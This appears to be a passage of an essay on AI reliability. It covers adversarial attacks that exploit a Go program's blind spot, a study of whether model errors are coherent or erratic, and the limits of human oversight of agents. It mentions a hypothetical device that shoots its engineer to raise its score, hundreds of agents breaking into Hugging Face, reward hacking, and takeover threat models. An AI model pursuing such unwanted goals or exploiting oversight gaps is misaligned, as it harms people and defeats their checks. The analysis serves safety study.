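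Stockfish played extremely well in these games and lost because it had too few pieces, so they aren't evidence of flaws in its play. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses its actual blind spots. In a "fortress", one player has more pieces but no way to break through, so the game will end in a draw. The essay shows a fortress that a beginner can recognise, but Stockfish, which relies on searching through possible moves, evaluates the position as clearly winning for the side with more pieces. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Stockfish corrects its evaluation only when that point comes within range of its search.

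Stockfish's blind spot for fortresses hardly helps its opponents. Fortresses are rare, and an opponent has to survive long enough to build one and then gets only a draw. A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it holds up in games the program plays against itself, and that detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the complexity.

The game of Go is a more hopeful example for human opponents. Researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. These programs won nearly every game by getting KataGo to make one kind of blunder, but otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat them. Human players learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo too. Further training protected KataGo against the known attack, but newly trained attackers still beat it.

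The difference is that the Go players could steer KataGo into a blind spot that lost it the whole game. To find that blind spot, the attacking programs needed a huge number of practice games against a copy of KataGo. Developers can practise against their own AI systems in this way, but people facing a rogue system they had never tested might get only one attempt. When we rely on a system, its blind spots help the people attacking us. If KataGo were guarding a building, for example, burglars could exploit its blunder to get in.

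### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A system that pursues the wrong goal will probably fail in the same direction each time, while random errors may cancel out or at least interfere with each other. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. Several of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

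error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and approaches 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

A simplified version works for the car-wash question. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and *w* is the share of runs that are wrong, then the squared bias is *w*² and the variance is *w*(1 − *w*). These add up to *w*, so the share from variance, which is the incoherence, is 1 − *w*. Incoherence is 0.7 for GPT-5, which was wrong in three runs out of ten, and 0 for a model that was wrong in all ten.

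Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In all of these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were about as successful as the short ones, but their failures were clearly more incoherent.

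Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. A model can be less coherent and still make fewer errors, because incoherence is the share of total error due to variance. If total error falls from 40 to 10 while the part due to variance falls from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, even though bias and variance have both fallen.

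Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that combining several answers reduces incoherence. This helps ordinary users, but it makes erratic failure a less dependable safeguard, because anyone with enough computing power can remove some of the incoherence.

Their measure also has a limitation that matters a lot for the calculator. The simplified formula scores any rare failure as almost entirely incoherent. Suppose a device shoots the engineer in 1% of its runs, always with perfect aim and always because his absence would raise its score. Its incoherence is 0.99 because the measure captures how much the outcome varies, even though the device pursues its goal competently in the few runs when it shoots.

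The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't look much like a hot mess either, because hundreds of agents worked for a long time towards the same unwanted end and achieved it. That is only one incident, but Hägele and colleagues mostly used short tasks with known answers and models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about how today's agents fail when they work together for days. They themselves conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

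Erratic performance may also remove a restraint. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece in Live Science, suggests that a truly intelligent system might realise that it depends on power stations, chips and technicians, and so avoid harming the people who keep it running. Its author worries more about "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives". Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be so prudent, but a system that can't foresee losing its electricity won't hold back for that reason.

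### Where to trust it

Erratic performance also makes it harder for people to know when to check a system's work. If a model makes an unpredictable mistake in one task out of 50, the user has to check all 50 or accept some errors.

A run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who sees an agent complete 100 tasks without a mistake may well stop watching it, even though an agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing the same. To be equally sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, the user would need to see about three million tasks without a failure.

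A system's stated confidence could help people find its mistakes, and two of the measures Rabanser and colleagues use separate the ways that confidence can go wrong. *Calibration* measures whether an agent that claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a task the agent got right has a higher stated confidence than one it got wrong. An agent that always says "95%" and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. With perfect discrimination, someone with 1,000 tasks and 50 mistakes could catch them all by checking the 50 least confident answers.

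AI advice can make users more confident while making their results worse. West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier (without the hype)* (2026) mentions a study in which AI advice reduced people's accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised their confidence from 30% to 76%. The questions were unusually hard, since people got only 27% right without help, so the effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a user who became more confident in this way would feel less need to check the answers.

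Many companies have responded by limiting how much their agents do without human intervention. Skorburg cites interviews and a survey by Pan and colleagues, who found that 68% of the working agents they could measure take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limit is sensible, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error 60% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. But it gives protection only as long as companies choose to keep it.

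Skorburg contrasts these agents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo spent more than a decade on its cars before offering the public a fully driverless service, starting with safety drivers in sunny suburbs with simple roads. By June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's cars had to become reliable before they got wider access, whereas companies have released language-model agents with many capabilities and left their reliability to improve later.

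He therefore expects the gap to prevent a sudden takeover but make a slower kind of harm more likely. To get reliable results from unreliable agents, companies will rebuild human work around them, and some of those changes may be very hard to reverse. He also thinks a catastrophe from "unreliable agents wired into weapons and infrastructure" is likely, though he expects humanity to recover. Such an agent wouldn't need a long plan, because people would already have built, loaded and connected the weapon.
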